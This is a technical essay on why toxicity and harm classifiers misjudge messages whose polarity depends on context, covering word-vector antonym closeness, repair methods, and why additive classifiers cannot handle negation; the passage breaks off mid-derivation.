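# Whether toxicity and harm classifiers fail when polarity depends on context

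## Polarity, context and the classifiers used as filters

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into categories. Newspapers, social networks and chatbot companies use classifiers as filters, which are called guard models when used with chatbots. The classifier scores each message for some kind of harm, and a high score sends the message to a moderator, triggers a warning or removes it. These filters are known to flag harmless messages because they contain an offensive word, and to pass cruel messages because they contain none. One possible cause is that computers represent words as lists of numbers, and opposites such as "good" and "bad" end up with similar lists. There are other possible causes, which need different fixes.

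Four short messages show the difficulty:

- "I will kill you tonight."
- "If the server hangs, kill the process and restart it."
- "I would never kill anyone."
- "He wrote 'I will kill you' to a colleague, and that is unforgivable."

All four contain the verb "kill", but only "I will kill you tonight" is a threat. The server advice uses the verb in a technical sense, the denial negates it, and the person writing about the colleague repeats a threat in order to condemn it. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that "kill" was among the five words that contributed most to the false alarms of OpenAI's service on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of subtle hate speech and harmless statements.

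### Polarity and the scales it refers to

Polarity is the side of a scale on which a word or message falls, such as positive or negative, harmful or harmless. The term comes from sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of opinions and feelings. *Recognizing Contextual Polarity* (Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann, 2009) separates a word's prior polarity, which a dictionary of positive and negative words would list, from its contextual polarity, which is the polarity of the expression in which the word appears. "Condemned" has a negative prior polarity, but it expresses no opinion in a sentence about a school building that the authorities condemned. The researchers also marked as positive a statement that some people had not succeeded in breaking a nation's will, since failing at something bad is good. Two annotators labelled 447 expressions from news articles and agreed on 82% of them, or 90%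 once the researchers set borderline cases aside. So people can usually work out contextual polarity from the document, and the information they use is also available to a machine.

Sentiment, toxicity, hate speech and harm are different scales, and a message can fall on the bad side of one and the good side of another. Sentiment, for Wilson and colleagues, is a positive or negative emotion, evaluation or stance. "I'm sad" is negative and hurts nobody. Toxicity concerns the effect on a conversation: Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines it as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. (Perspective is a free scoring service from Jigsaw, a Google offshoot; it closes after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.)

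*Learning from the Worst*, a 2020 paper on a dataset for training hate detectors, adopts a definition of hate speech as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) points out that an attack on one person may not qualify, because it may have nothing to do with that person's identity. "I will kill you tonight" is therefore toxic but not hate speech.

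Harm is the widest of these scales. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's moderation service, lists harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on illicit acts. Its example of illicit advice is the phrase "how to shoplift", which is polite and carries no sentiment. The violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or injury, whatever the writer thinks of it. A high score for the message about the colleague would be defensible under violence but a mistake under harassment.

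Researchers also disagree about what counts as hateful or abusive. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) describes large variation in the definitions behind existing datasets, and *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) reports a direct conflict over counterspeech, meaning messages that answer or oppose hateful speech, often by quoting it. An earlier scheme treats counterspeech as non-abusive even if it contains hateful content, but the 2025 taxonomy classifies a hateful reply to abuse as abuse. A classifier trained under one scheme and tested under the other will appear to misjudge polarity, although the cause is a difference in definitions.

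### From a message to an action

The program first cuts the text into words or pieces of words and looks up a vector for each. A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that stands for a word and that a program has learned from the words that occur around it. In most current systems an encoder then takes over. This is a neural network that turns the whole text into new vectors, in which each word's representation depends on the others, so that "kill" beside "process" need not get the same numbers as "kill" beside "you". In a common design the network condenses the message into one vector, h, and computes a score s from it:

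s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights and b is a constant, both learned in training. To compute w·h, the program multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the products. The rest of the formula converts this total to a score between 0 and 1. The website's operator chooses a threshold, and the filter flags any message that scores above it.

Commercial services usually return several scores at once. OpenAI's gives one for each category of harm, and Perspective gives separate scores for insults, threats and attacks on identity. According to an explanation that a user quoted in a GitHub discussion, a toxicity score of 0.8 means that eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic. On that reading, the score doesn't measure severity, and a mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss.

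The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, an older guide to software for comment sections, describes how one product uses the score. The default threshold is 0.8. A commenter whose draft scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. The new version appears on the page if it scores below the threshold. Otherwise it goes to a moderator, who sees the score and decides. Other sites use harsher or gentler measures. Besides deletion, Hartmann and colleagues list age barriers, blocking by country, temporary holds, warning labels and exclusion from recommendations. Some operators send only the messages near the threshold to a human.

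OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. It warns that a chatbot's refusal to help with something harmful can trigger a flag because the refusal discusses the harmful thing. The company also expects to keep upgrading the model behind the service, so rules that rely on its scores may need recalibration.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless message that the filter flags, and a false negative is a harmful message that it doesn't. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives the counts of both errors for a toxicity classifier on 4,000 comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity.

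| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic comments | 3,566 | 118 |
| Toxic comments | 120 | 196 |

The classifier wrongly flagged 3.2% of the non-toxic comments and missed 38% of the toxic ones. The paper takes the near-equal numbers of these errors, 118 and 120, as a sign that the model leans neither towards flagging too much nor towards flagging too little. That doesn't follow, because non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by more than eleven to one. The classifier's overall accuracy was 94%, only two percentage points higher than that of a filter that never flagged anything. Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 62%.

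On a large platform, a greater share of the messages a filter flags are harmless, since harmful messages are rarer there. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20 to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Suppose that 200 posts in 100,000 break a rule, and that a filter has the error rates just given. It would catch about 124 of them and wrongly flag about 3,200 harmless posts. The operator would have to raise the threshold, which lets more harmful messages through. How far to raise it depends on the use. A children's game can tolerate false alarms, but a forum for survivors of abuse cannot, because its members quote what abusers wrote to them.

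Meta reports that its enforcement precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was wrong. Meta acknowledges that the people who label its samples also make mistakes, and precision doesn't count the violations that nobody caught. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees complained to the *Guardian* that the company's AI systems miss nuance. The company replied that in its own tests, its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people do.

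### Context inside the message and outside it

Some of the cues that determine polarity are in the message itself, such as negation, quotation marks and neighbouring words. Wilson and colleagues point out that a negation can be right beside the word it affects ("not good") or at the other end of the clause ("no one thinks that it's good"). They also note that the "not" in "not only good but amazing" strengthens the praise, so a rule that flips the polarity at every "not" would misread that phrase.

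Polarity also depends on context outside the message: the earlier messages, the speaker, the audience and the purpose. "Do it tonight" is friendly advice to someone putting off a job application. As a reply to someone who has written about suicide, it urges them to kill themselves. Whether a reclaimed slur is toxic depends on the speaker, because members of the group it targets use it in a friendly or proud sense. The audience matters too, because readers differ in what they find toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic.

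The distinction matters when deciding who or what is responsible for an error. A better encoder can use a "never" that is in the text, but no encoder can use an earlier comment that the website did not send. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a paper on language models as raters of toxicity, separates the two by asking the same yes-or-no question twice, once with the reply alone and once with the earlier comment above it and an instruction to judge only the reply. Any systematic change in the verdicts then comes from context outside the message.

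A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one small respect, chosen so that the tester knows whether the correct label should change. For example, "I would kill him" and "I would never kill him" should get different labels, while two neutral sentences that differ only in an identity term, a word that names a social group, should get the same label. Hartmann and colleagues built many thousands of pairs of the second kind by replacing the name of a minority with that of the corresponding majority. Sentences with the term "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than those with its majority counterpart. If the threshold for flagging is 0.8, a difference of that size is enough to get a sentence flagged that would otherwise score 0.6.

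### Three claims and their rivals

The suspicion about word vectors can be written as a chain:

1. Word vectors place opposites close together.
2. A classifier built on such vectors cannot separate the opposites, and so misjudges messages whose polarity depends on context.
3. The filters that companies actually run fail for that reason.

The first claim can be true even if the second is false. Two vectors can be close and still differ, and a classifier's weights can magnify a small difference. The encoder also changes the vectors before the classifier produces a score. Even if the second claim holds for a simple classifier in a laboratory, we might learn little from that about the third.

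*Not-in-Perspective*, a 2026 paper on a reasoning module that wraps around toxicity classifiers, reports that inserting "not" into a comment changes Perspective's score only slightly, which fits the chain. The paper calls this kind of attack fundamentally difficult for machine learning. The result alone doesn't establish that, because a classifier trained on few negated insults would behave the same way. Hartmann and colleagues audited five services and went through about 2,000 errors by hand. Negation accounted for at most 5% of the false positives and 4% of the false negatives on any service, while implied hate accounted for 19 to 28% of the false negatives. Those shares depend on how many negated sentences were in the test data, so they don't prove that the services handle negation well, but they suggest that a theory about opposites would leave most of the errors unexplained.

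A rival explanation is that classifiers learn shortcuts, surface features that predict the label in training but are not what makes a message harmful. If most of the training sentences with the word "gay" are abusive, the word itself will raise the score, however good the vectors are. OpenAI's experience supports this explanation. Its information for developers on a 2024 moderation model describes sentence templates filled either with a real group, to make a hateful example, or with an object such as a "black blanket", to make a safe one. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier version's score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure where 1 is perfect. That improvement would be surprising if the representation of words had made the distinction impossible.

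A badly set threshold is another possible explanation. On ToxiGen, in tests from 2024, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its AUC, the probability that a random hateful statement scores higher than a random harmless one, was 82.9%. The scores therefore distinguished the two groups fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful statements. But the threshold doesn't explain all of Perspective's errors. On HateXplain, a collection of short and mostly explicit posts, it wrongly flagged 42.3% of the harmless posts, and its AUC was 70.2%, too low for any threshold to separate hateful posts from harmless ones well.

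A classifier can also fail because it lacks information, though it can be hard to tell from a single case whether that was the cause. In August 2026 Singh, in *How Meta decides when AI can remove posts*, reported an Indian official's complaint that Meta had taken down a government department's post about the extradition of "pro-Khalistan" fugitives (Khalistan is the Sikh state that separatists want) because its system had detected that term. The official blamed a failure to understand context. Meta says that its systems do take context into account and remove posts on their own only when they are nearly certain of a violation. The post itself mentioned the extradition, but the classifier may or may not have received the information that the author was a government department. A list of forbidden words, a shortcut learned from the training data, a missing author field or a threshold set too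 low could each have caused the removal.

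## Why word vectors place opposites close together

Word vectors place many opposites close together because of how programs learn them. A program receives a large collection of text, such as the whole of Wikipedia, and calculates which words tend to occur near which others, without being given definitions. This method assumes the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. *Why So Down?* (Salle and Villavicencio, 2019) traces the hypothesis to Zellig Harris in 1954 and quotes John Firth's 1957 version, "a word is characterized by the company that it keeps".

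The hypothesis works well for synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch". It works less well for opposites, or antonyms, because they have nearly everything in common. "Hot" and "cold" both describe temperature, both apply to soup and weather, and both follow "very". *Uncovering Distributional Differences between Synonyms and Antonyms in a Word Space Model* (Scheible, Schulte im Walde and Springorum, 2013) describes antonyms as words at opposite poles of one dimension, on which synonyms would be close together.

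### Counting neighbours

The simplest way to build a word vector is to count. The program slides a window a few words wide along the text. For each word w in the middle of the window, it adds one to the count M(w, c) of every word c on either side. Each row of the resulting table is already a crude word vector. Here are two rows of an invented table with five context words:

| | very | service | weather | delighted | refund |
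|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 40 | 30 | 20 | 9 | 1 |
| bad | 40 | 30 | 20 | 1 | 9 |

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a| × |b|)

The program computes a·b the same way as w·h in the scoring formula, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of a·a. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For "good" and "bad", a·b is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 9 + 9 = 2,918, and each row has a squared length of 2,982, so the cosine is about 0.98. People call both service and weather good or bad, so most counts match. Only the counts for "delighted" and "refund" differ, and those words are rare.

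Raw counts give too much influence to words like "very", which occur near almost everything. Many methods therefore replace each count with the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two words:

PMI(w, c) = log [ M(w, c) × N / (M(w) × M(c)) ]

M(w) is the total of the word's row, M(c) the total of the context's column and N the total of the whole table. PMI is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they occur together more often. It is minus infinity for a pair that never occurs together, so many programs set every negative value to zero. Salle and Villavicencio found that vectors made this way did about as well in their tests as vectors that kept some of the negative values.

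Suppose the two rows belong to a larger table in which N is 10,000 and the five columns add up to 800, 600, 400, 100 and 100. "Good" then occurs with "very", "service" and "weather" five times as often as expected by chance, so the PMI for each is log 5, or 1.61. It occurs with "delighted" nine times as often as expected (2.20) and with "refund" exactly as often (0). For "bad", the values for "delighted" and "refund" are swapped. The cosine drops from 0.98 to 0.62, which is an improvement, but the two words remain fairly close because "service" and "weather" occur with both of them more than with "carburettor" or "Tuesday".

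### Predicting neighbours

Word2vec, a program that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, predicts neighbours instead of counting them. One of its two methods, skip-gram, takes a word and tries to guess the words around it. Pham, Lazaridou and Baroni (2015), in *A Multitask Objective to Inject Lexical Contrast into Distributional Semantics*, write out the quantity that it maximises:

(1/T) Σ_t Σ_j log p(w_(t+j) | w_t)

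T is the number of words in the text, t runs through them one by one, and j runs through the positions in the window around t, leaving out t itself. The probability of a neighbour c, given the middle word w, is

p(c | w) = exp(u_c·v_w) / Σ_c′ exp(u_c′·v_w)

Every word has two vectors, v for when it is the middle word and u for when it is a neighbour. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program starts with random numbers in the vectors and adjusts them until the real neighbours become more probable.

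This formula uses the vector for "good" only to predict the word's neighbours. If "good" and "bad" had the same neighbours in the same proportions, one vector would be the best choice for both words.

The sum over the vocabulary is slow to compute, so programs usually take a short cut called negative sampling. They train the vectors to tell each real pair of neighbours from k pairs with a randomly chosen word. Ono, Miwa and Sasaki (2015), in *Word Embedding-based Antonym Detection using Thesauri and Distributional Information*, give this objective in terms of counts. With x for u_c·v_w, each pair of words contributes

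M(w, c) log σ(x) + k M(w) P(c) log σ(−x)

where P(c) is the chance of drawing c at random and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), the same function that turns a classifier's total into a score. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives e^x = M(w, c) / (k M(w) P(c)). If the random words come up as often as they do in the text, P(c) is M(c)/N, and so

x = PMI(w, c) − log k

Skip-gram thus learns a compressed version of the PMI table without constructing the table itself. Salle and Villavicencio credit this result to Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg (2014). The derivation assumes vectors long enough to fit every pair separately. In practice, a vector has perhaps 300 numbers for a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words, so the fit is approximate.

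Subtracting the formula for "bad" from the formula for "good" cancels the term log k, so u_c·(v_good − v_bad) equals PMI(good, c) − PMI(bad, c). In the invented table, this difference is 0 for "very", "service" and "weather", but +2.20 for "delighted" and −2.20 for "refund". The shared contexts make the two vectors similar, but the few contexts that differ still keep them somewhat apart.

### Close does not mean inseparable

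Instead of using the cosine, a classifier can multiply each context word's count by a weight and add the results. With the weights (0, 0, 0, 1, −1) for the five context words, "good" gets 9 − 1 = +8 and "bad" gets 1 − 9 = −8. The two words have a cosine of 0.98, but their scores have opposite signs because the zero weights remove the 90 counts on which the words agree. A program can learn such weights from enough labelled reviews.

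So the second claim, that a classifier can't separate opposites with similar vectors, doesn't follow from the first. It could still be true in practice, because the contexts that distinguish opposites may be so rare that random variation hides them, or a vector of 300 numbers may be too small to preserve them.

Real text does contain contexts that fit a word but not its opposite, and people use them. Scheible and colleagues describe an experiment by Walter Charles and George Miller (1991), who blanked out words in sentences and asked people which word belonged where. People often confused synonyms but rarely confused antonyms. Scheible and colleagues looked for the clues that make this possible. They expected nouns such as "man", "woman" and "child" to be of little use, because any noun that "happy" can describe, "unhappy" can describe too. They expected verbs to help more, since a happy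 man smiles and sings while an unhappy one cries and moans.

They tested this on 97 synonym pairs and 97 antonym pairs of German adjectives, with a separate set of vectors for each class of context word. With only verbs as context, a single cosine cut-off separated synonyms from antonyms with 66.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The best result, 70.6%, also used verbs. It came from comparing each word's synonym with its antonym and counting only contexts in which both adjectives of a pair described the same nouns. Nouns gave the worst results overall. An accuracy of 70% is far from perfect, but it is enough to reject the idea that opposites appear in the same contexts.

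### How close opposites are in practice

*Symmetric Pattern Based Word Embeddings for Improved Word Similarity Prediction* (Schwartz, Reichart and Rappoport, 2015) reports skip-gram cosines of 0.73 for "accept" and "reject" and 0.71 for "long" and "short". It also compares skip-gram with human judgement on SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity. People's ratings placed "bottom" and "top" in the least similar tenth of the pairs, but skip-gram placed them in the most similar tenth. Skip-gram placed "necessary" and "unnecessary" in the second most similar tenth.

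*Refining Word Embeddings for Sentiment Analysis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measures how often word vectors place words of opposite polarity close together. It uses a dictionary of 13,915 English words, each with a valence score from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive). "Good" scores 7.89 and "bad" 3.24. For each word, it takes the ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary and counts those on the other side of the scale's midpoint. In one example, the ten neighbours of "good" include two such words, "bad" and "lousy", or 20%. The average was 24.3% for word2vec and 24.0% for GloVe, another widely used set of word vectors. About three in four neighbours were on the same side as the word, so the vectors do contain a good deal of information about polarity.

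Jadi, Claveau and colleagues report worse results in *Evaluating Lexical Similarity to Build Sentiment Similarity*. They ranked the neighbours of each word by word2vec similarity and again by closeness in valence, and the two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.1. In a separate dictionary of emotional words, 46% of the ten nearest neighbours had the same positive or negative label as the word itself, compared with 18% for a random ranking. The other 54% were not all opposites, since many words have neither label. The dictionaries may account for part of the weak correlation, since two of them had a correlation of just 0.37 with each other.

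Ono and colleagues tested word vectors built from Wikipedia text on 950 vocabulary questions from the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test. Each question gives a word and asks which of five candidates is most nearly its opposite. The program picked the candidate least similar to the given word and was right on about 8% of the questions, well below the 20% expected from guessing. A program that looks for the most distant word will tend to choose an unrelated one, because the true opposite appears in similar contexts to the given word.

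Training word vectors on more specialised text does not necessarily separate opposites. Financial analysts use a word list by Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald to tell good company news from bad. *Do Word Embeddings Really Understand Loughran-McDonald's Polarities?* (2021) found that, in vectors trained on a financial corpus, the similarity between the list's positive and negative words was never the lowest it measured.

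### Pulling opposites apart

Researchers have tried for more than a decade to move opposites apart. Ordinary latent semantic analysis builds a table with a row for each document and a column for each word, then compresses it in a way that roughly preserves the cosines between columns. In *Polarity Inducing Latent Semantic Analysis*, Yih, Zweig and Platt use thesaurus entries as the documents, each containing a word, its synonyms and its antonyms. For example, the entries for "acrimony" and "affection" both contain "acrimony", "rancor", "goodwill" and "affection". If every occurrence counts as 1, the columns for all four words are (1, 1) and every cosine between them is 1.

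To separate opposites, the method puts a minus sign before the antonyms in each thesaurus entry. "Acrimony" and "rancor" become (1, −1), "goodwill" and "affection" become (−1, 1), and the cosine between the two groups is −1. In the full thesaurus, "contemptible" moved from among the words most similar to "admirable" to among the least similar. On the examination questions, the method had an F-score of 0.77, compared with 0.59 for looking up the antonyms in the same thesaurus. The F-score combines precision with the share of all questions answered correctly.

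Any method of this kind depends on what the thesaurus includes. Yih and colleagues noticed that the words missing from theirs were either very rare or offensive, such as "moronic". The thesaurus left out offensive words, which are the ones a toxicity filter needs most. They estimated vectors for missing words from Wikipedia, which let them attempt 75 more questions, but they got only 33 right.

Pham and colleagues change the training of the vectors instead. Their lexical contrast model keeps the skip-gram objective and adds a penalty for each word w with a synonym s and an antonym a:

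max(0, Δ − cos(w, s) + cos(w, a))

The penalty disappears once the synonym is closer than the antonym by at least the margin Δ. The model was trained on about 800 million words of Wikipedia, with 15,000 synonym pairs and 7,500 antonym pairs from the dictionary database WordNet. The chance that a random synonym pair had a higher cosine than a random antonym pair rose from 62% to 78%. When the WordNet information about the test words was withheld, the chance rose only to 66%, so only a small part of the gain carried over to words that WordNet did not cover.

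Schwartz and colleagues need no dictionary. They count how often two words appear together in phrases like "X and Y" or "X or Y", where the words can change places. Two of these patterns, "from X to Y" and "either X or Y", are typical of opposites ("from bottom to top", "either high or low"). Calling the table for these two patterns A and the table for all the other patterns S, they compute

S − β × A

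with β usually 7 or 10. The subtraction pushes down any pair that often appears in the patterns for opposites. It moved "narrow" and "wide" from the seventh tenth of the similarity ranking to the lowest, and raised the correlation with human ratings on SimLex-999 from 0.434 to 0.517. Skip-gram scored 0.462.

Another approach is to adjust finished vectors. *Emotional Embeddings* (2019) describes counter-fitting, a 2016 method by Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues that moves the vectors of similar words closer together and those of opposites further apart. Yu and colleagues use valence scores instead of lists of antonyms. For each word, they take the ten nearest neighbours and rank them again by how close their valence is to the word's own. For "good", "excellent" comes first with a weight of 1, "great" second with 1/2, and "bad" ninth with 1/9. The word then moves to a weighted average of its old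 position and those of its neighbours. This draws "good" more strongly towards "excellent" but does not push it away from "bad". Even so, the share of neighbours with the wrong polarity fell from about 24% to about 14%.

### Whether the repairs help classifiers

If classifiers fail because opposites are close together, then moving the opposites apart should noticeably improve the classifiers. Most work on separating opposites doesn't test this. Yih and colleagues tested their method on examination questions, Schwartz and colleagues on similarity ratings, and Pham and colleagues on relations between words.

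Yu and colleagues tested this by training four kinds of neural network to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, once with ordinary vectors and once with refined ones. The table gives the percentage of 1,821 test sentences that each network labelled correctly.

| Network | word2vec | Refined word2vec | GloVe | Refined GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep averaging network | 84.5 | 87.0 | 85.7 | 87.3 |
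| Convolutional network | 87.2 | 87.9 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Bi-LSTM (reads in both directions) | 86.3 | 88.2 | 87.5 | 88.6 |
| Tree-LSTM (follows the grammar) | 86.7 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 90.3 |

The refined vectors did better in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points. The smallest gain is about 13 sentences and could be due to chance. Together, the results suggest a real but modest effect, with the refinement removing between 5% and 16% of each network's errors. With the ordinary vectors, in which a quarter of a word's neighbours have the wrong polarity, the networks already classified 84.5 to 89.1% of the sentences correctly. They could not have done that if they had been unable to distinguish "good" from "bad".

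The modest gain is hard to attribute to distance alone, because the refinement also brings in valence scores that people gave to thousands of words, and a network might benefit from those scores wherever the vectors were placed. Yu and colleagues didn't test this by giving the network the scores as an extra input and leaving the vectors unchanged. In their tests, having fewer neighbours with the wrong polarity also didn't reliably improve classification. Only 18.5% of neighbours had the wrong polarity in HyRank, a set of vectors that other researchers had trained on sentiment labels, against 24.0% in GloVe. Yet HyRank did slightly worse than GloVe in the Bi-LSTM (87.3% against 87.5%) and nearly a point worse in the Tree-LSTM.

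*The POLAR Framework* (2020) converts ordinary word vectors so that each number is a word's position on a scale between two opposites. On the same film-review sentences, classifiers that used the average of these vectors were about as accurate as those that used the original vectors, or slightly more accurate. A plausible explanation is that the classifiers could already extract most of the information they needed from the ordinary vectors.

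Training on sentiment can also rearrange the vectors without any separate repair, if the network is free to change them. *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (2019) applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which vectors vary most, to the word vectors inside a Czech sentiment classifier. That direction seemed to correspond to polarity, with the Czech words for "stupidity" and "worse" in one corner. *The Pupil Has Become the Master* (2019) reports a similar change in vectors adapted to sentiment analysis, with high cosines between words of the same polarity and low ones between words of opposite polarity. But a word that never occurs in the labelled texts isn't corrected this way, which may matter for rare insults and new slang.

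*SoftMCL* (2024) repeats the complaint about closeness, although much of this evidence predates it. The paper says that "good" is very similar to "bad" in ordinary vectors, and concludes that two sentences that differ only in those words will get similar representations. The representations probably will be similar, but a classifier may still be able to tell the sentences apart.

### What ordinary vectors already contain

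Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020), in *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, tested whether ordinary vectors contain the information that separates opposites. They used a classifier to predict from two words' vectors whether the words were synonyms or antonyms. It was right 65 to 73% of the time across four sets of ordinary vectors, and did best with those from FastText, a successor to word2vec that also uses pieces of words.

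They then trained a small neural network, which they call a contrasting map, to turn each ordinary vector into a shorter one. They gave it a word, a synonym and an antonym at a time, and adjusted it so that the synonym ended up closer to the word than the antonym did. The training set had 65,292 pairs and the test set had 14,788. No word appeared in both sets, so the network couldn't rely on memorising which words were opposites.

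| Vectors | Ordinary | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 67% | 85% |
| GloVe, from Wikipedia | 65% | 75% |
| GloVe, from Google News | 67% | 84% |
| FastText | 73% | 88% |

The increase is strong evidence that ordinary vectors contain the distinction. The map learned from other words what to look for, but its only input for a test word was the ordinary vector, so it could not have found a distinction that the vector lacked. The 65 to 73% for unprocessed vectors is harder to judge because the paper doesn't state what share of the test pairs were synonyms, so we can't tell how well a classifier would do by always giving the more common answer. The test set also has some odd labels, such as listing "mother" and "father" as synonyms, which meant the map was marked wrong for placing them far apart. Placing "ceiling" close to "floor" was one of its clearer mistakes.

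Telling synonyms from antonyms is not the same as recognising polarity, since "ceiling" and "floor" are opposites but neither is positive. Samenko and colleagues therefore tested the mapped vectors in classifiers of whole texts. They used logistic regression, which scores a text by a weighted sum, first with FastText vectors alone and then with the mapped vectors added. Accuracy rose from 69% to 77% on book reviews and from 72% to 78% on electronics reviews, but only from 86% to 88% on a large set of film reviews. On a public collection of toxic comments, it rose from 94% to 95%.

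The larger gains suggest that vectors can contain information that is hard to use. Logistic regression can only weight and add its inputs, while the map can perform more complicated transformations and also added knowledge from the dictionaries. So placing opposites close together may handicap a simple classifier of book reviews.

The toxicity result matters most for filters, and it gives very little support to the suspicion about word vectors. Separating the opposites raised the classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point, from 94%. But accuracy can be high simply because most comments are harmless, and a small overall gain could hide a larger one on the few comments that depend on an antonym. Samenko and colleagues do not report results for such comments.

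### One word with two polarities

Separating "good" from "bad" doesn't help with a word that is positive in one context and negative in another. "Unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but criticism of a car's steering. Suppose that in film reviews it occurs nine times near "delighted" and once near "refund", and that in car reviews these counts are reversed. A program that learns from both sets of reviews adds the counts and gets 10 for each. The weights that gave "good" +8 and "bad" −8 give "unpredictable" 0. The vector averages the two uses, so the classifier treats the word as neutral in both.

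The words beside it could make up for this, but not in a classifier that only adds. Suppose that each word contributes a fixed amount, and that a positive total means praise. It has to get four phrases right:

- "unpredictable plot" (praise)
- "predictable plot" (criticism)
- "unpredictable steering" (criticism)
- "predictable steering" (praise)

The phrases about the plot require "unpredictable" to contribute more than "predictable", since the other words are the same, while the phrases about the steering require it to contribute less. No set of numbers can satisfy both conditions. Better word vectors don't change this, because they still give each word a single contribution.

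The same limit applies to "kill". An additive classifier can avoid flagging the advice to "kill the process" by treating "process" and "server" as signs of harmlessness, but it will then also lower the toxicity score of a real threat that mentions a server.

A thesaurus or a valence dictionary can't solve this problem either, because many words have different opposites in different senses. In the data of Scheible and colleagues, the German word for "sweet" has "cute" as a synonym and "sour" as an antonym, which belong to different scales. Moving the vector for "sweet" away from "sour" changes it for sweet kittens as well as sweet apples. A dictionary with one valence score per word has a similar problem with "unpredictable", which is positive for a film's plot but negative for a car's steering.

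One possible remedy is to give a word several vectors. *sense2vec* (2015) tried this on film reviews by marking every adjective with the polarity of the review that contained it and learning a separate vector for each polarity. In negative reviews, the nearest neighbours of "bad" were "terrible", "horrible" and "awful". In positive reviews, its nearest neighbour was "good", with a cosine similarity of 0.75, followed by "wrong" and "funny". Some opposites still remained close, as the vectors for "bad" and "good" in negative reviews had a cosine similarity of 0.86.

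The method is awkward for a filter because the program must already know the review's label, positive or negative, to pick the right vector for "bad", and the classifier is supposed to predict that label. An encoder doesn't need the label because it computes a new vector for "bad" from the sentence containing the word.

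## How negation enters the score of a sentence

To score "good" as praise and "not good" as criticism, a classifier has to let "not" change the effect of "good". Some classifiers can't do this, no matter how good their word vectors are. Encoders can, but training does not always teach them to. Even when an encoder records a negation, a filter can lose it when it compares texts.

### Why a sum of word scores cannot reverse polarity

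Take a sentiment classifier that adds a number a(w) for each word w to a constant b, and labels a text positive if the total exceeds a threshold t. Suppose that it labels the single words "good" and "bad" correctly:

b + a(good) > t > b + a(bad)

It follows that a(good) > a(bad). Now suppose that it also labels the negated phrases correctly, with "not good" below the threshold and "not bad" above it:

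b + a(not) + a(good) < t < b + a(not) + a(bad)

Subtracting b and a(not) from both ends leaves a(good) < a(bad), which is a contradiction. No choice of numbers gets all four texts right.

Averaging the words' contributions instead of adding them doesn't help, because it halves the total for both negated phrases. Converting the total to a score between 0 and 1 doesn't help either, because a higher total always gives a higher score. The proof also covers a classifier that averages word vectors and multiplies the result by one list of weights, w, because each word with vector v then contributes a fixed amount, w·v.

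Such a classifier can still get three of the four right. Suppose b and t are 0, and the weights are +2 for "good", −2 for "bad" and −3 for "not". Then "not good" scores −1, which is correctly negative, but "not bad" scores −5, lower than "bad" alone. A classifier could easily learn weights like these from reviews in which "not" is more common in complaints than in praise.

A toxicity filter needs the reversal less often, because denying something harmless usually leaves it harmless. The filter could subtract a fixed amount for "never" and so pass "I would never kill anyone". It would then subtract the same amount from "I will kill you and they will never find you". And some harmless statements do become abusive under negation:

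- "You deserve to live." (harmless)
- "You deserve to die." (harmful)
- "You don't deserve to live." (harmful)
- "You don't deserve to die." (harmless)

An additive filter must get at least one of these sentences wrong, by the same contradiction as with "not good" and "not bad".

### What escapes the proof

The proof assumes that a word contributes the same amount wherever it occurs. One way to drop this assumption is to treat pairs of neighbouring words as features, so that "not good" has its own number. If "good" is worth +2, "not" 0 and the pair −4, the phrase gets −2. The pair has to occur often enough in the training data for the program to learn its number, and it does not cover "not very good" or "no one thinks that it's good". Features of three or four words would cover some of these phrases, but they occur less often than pairs.

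Another way out is a nonlinear layer between the words and the final sum. Write [not] for a number that is 1 if the text contains "not" and 0 otherwise, and likewise for other words. The layer computes

u = max(0, [not] + [good] − 1)

v = max(0, [not] + [bad] − 1)

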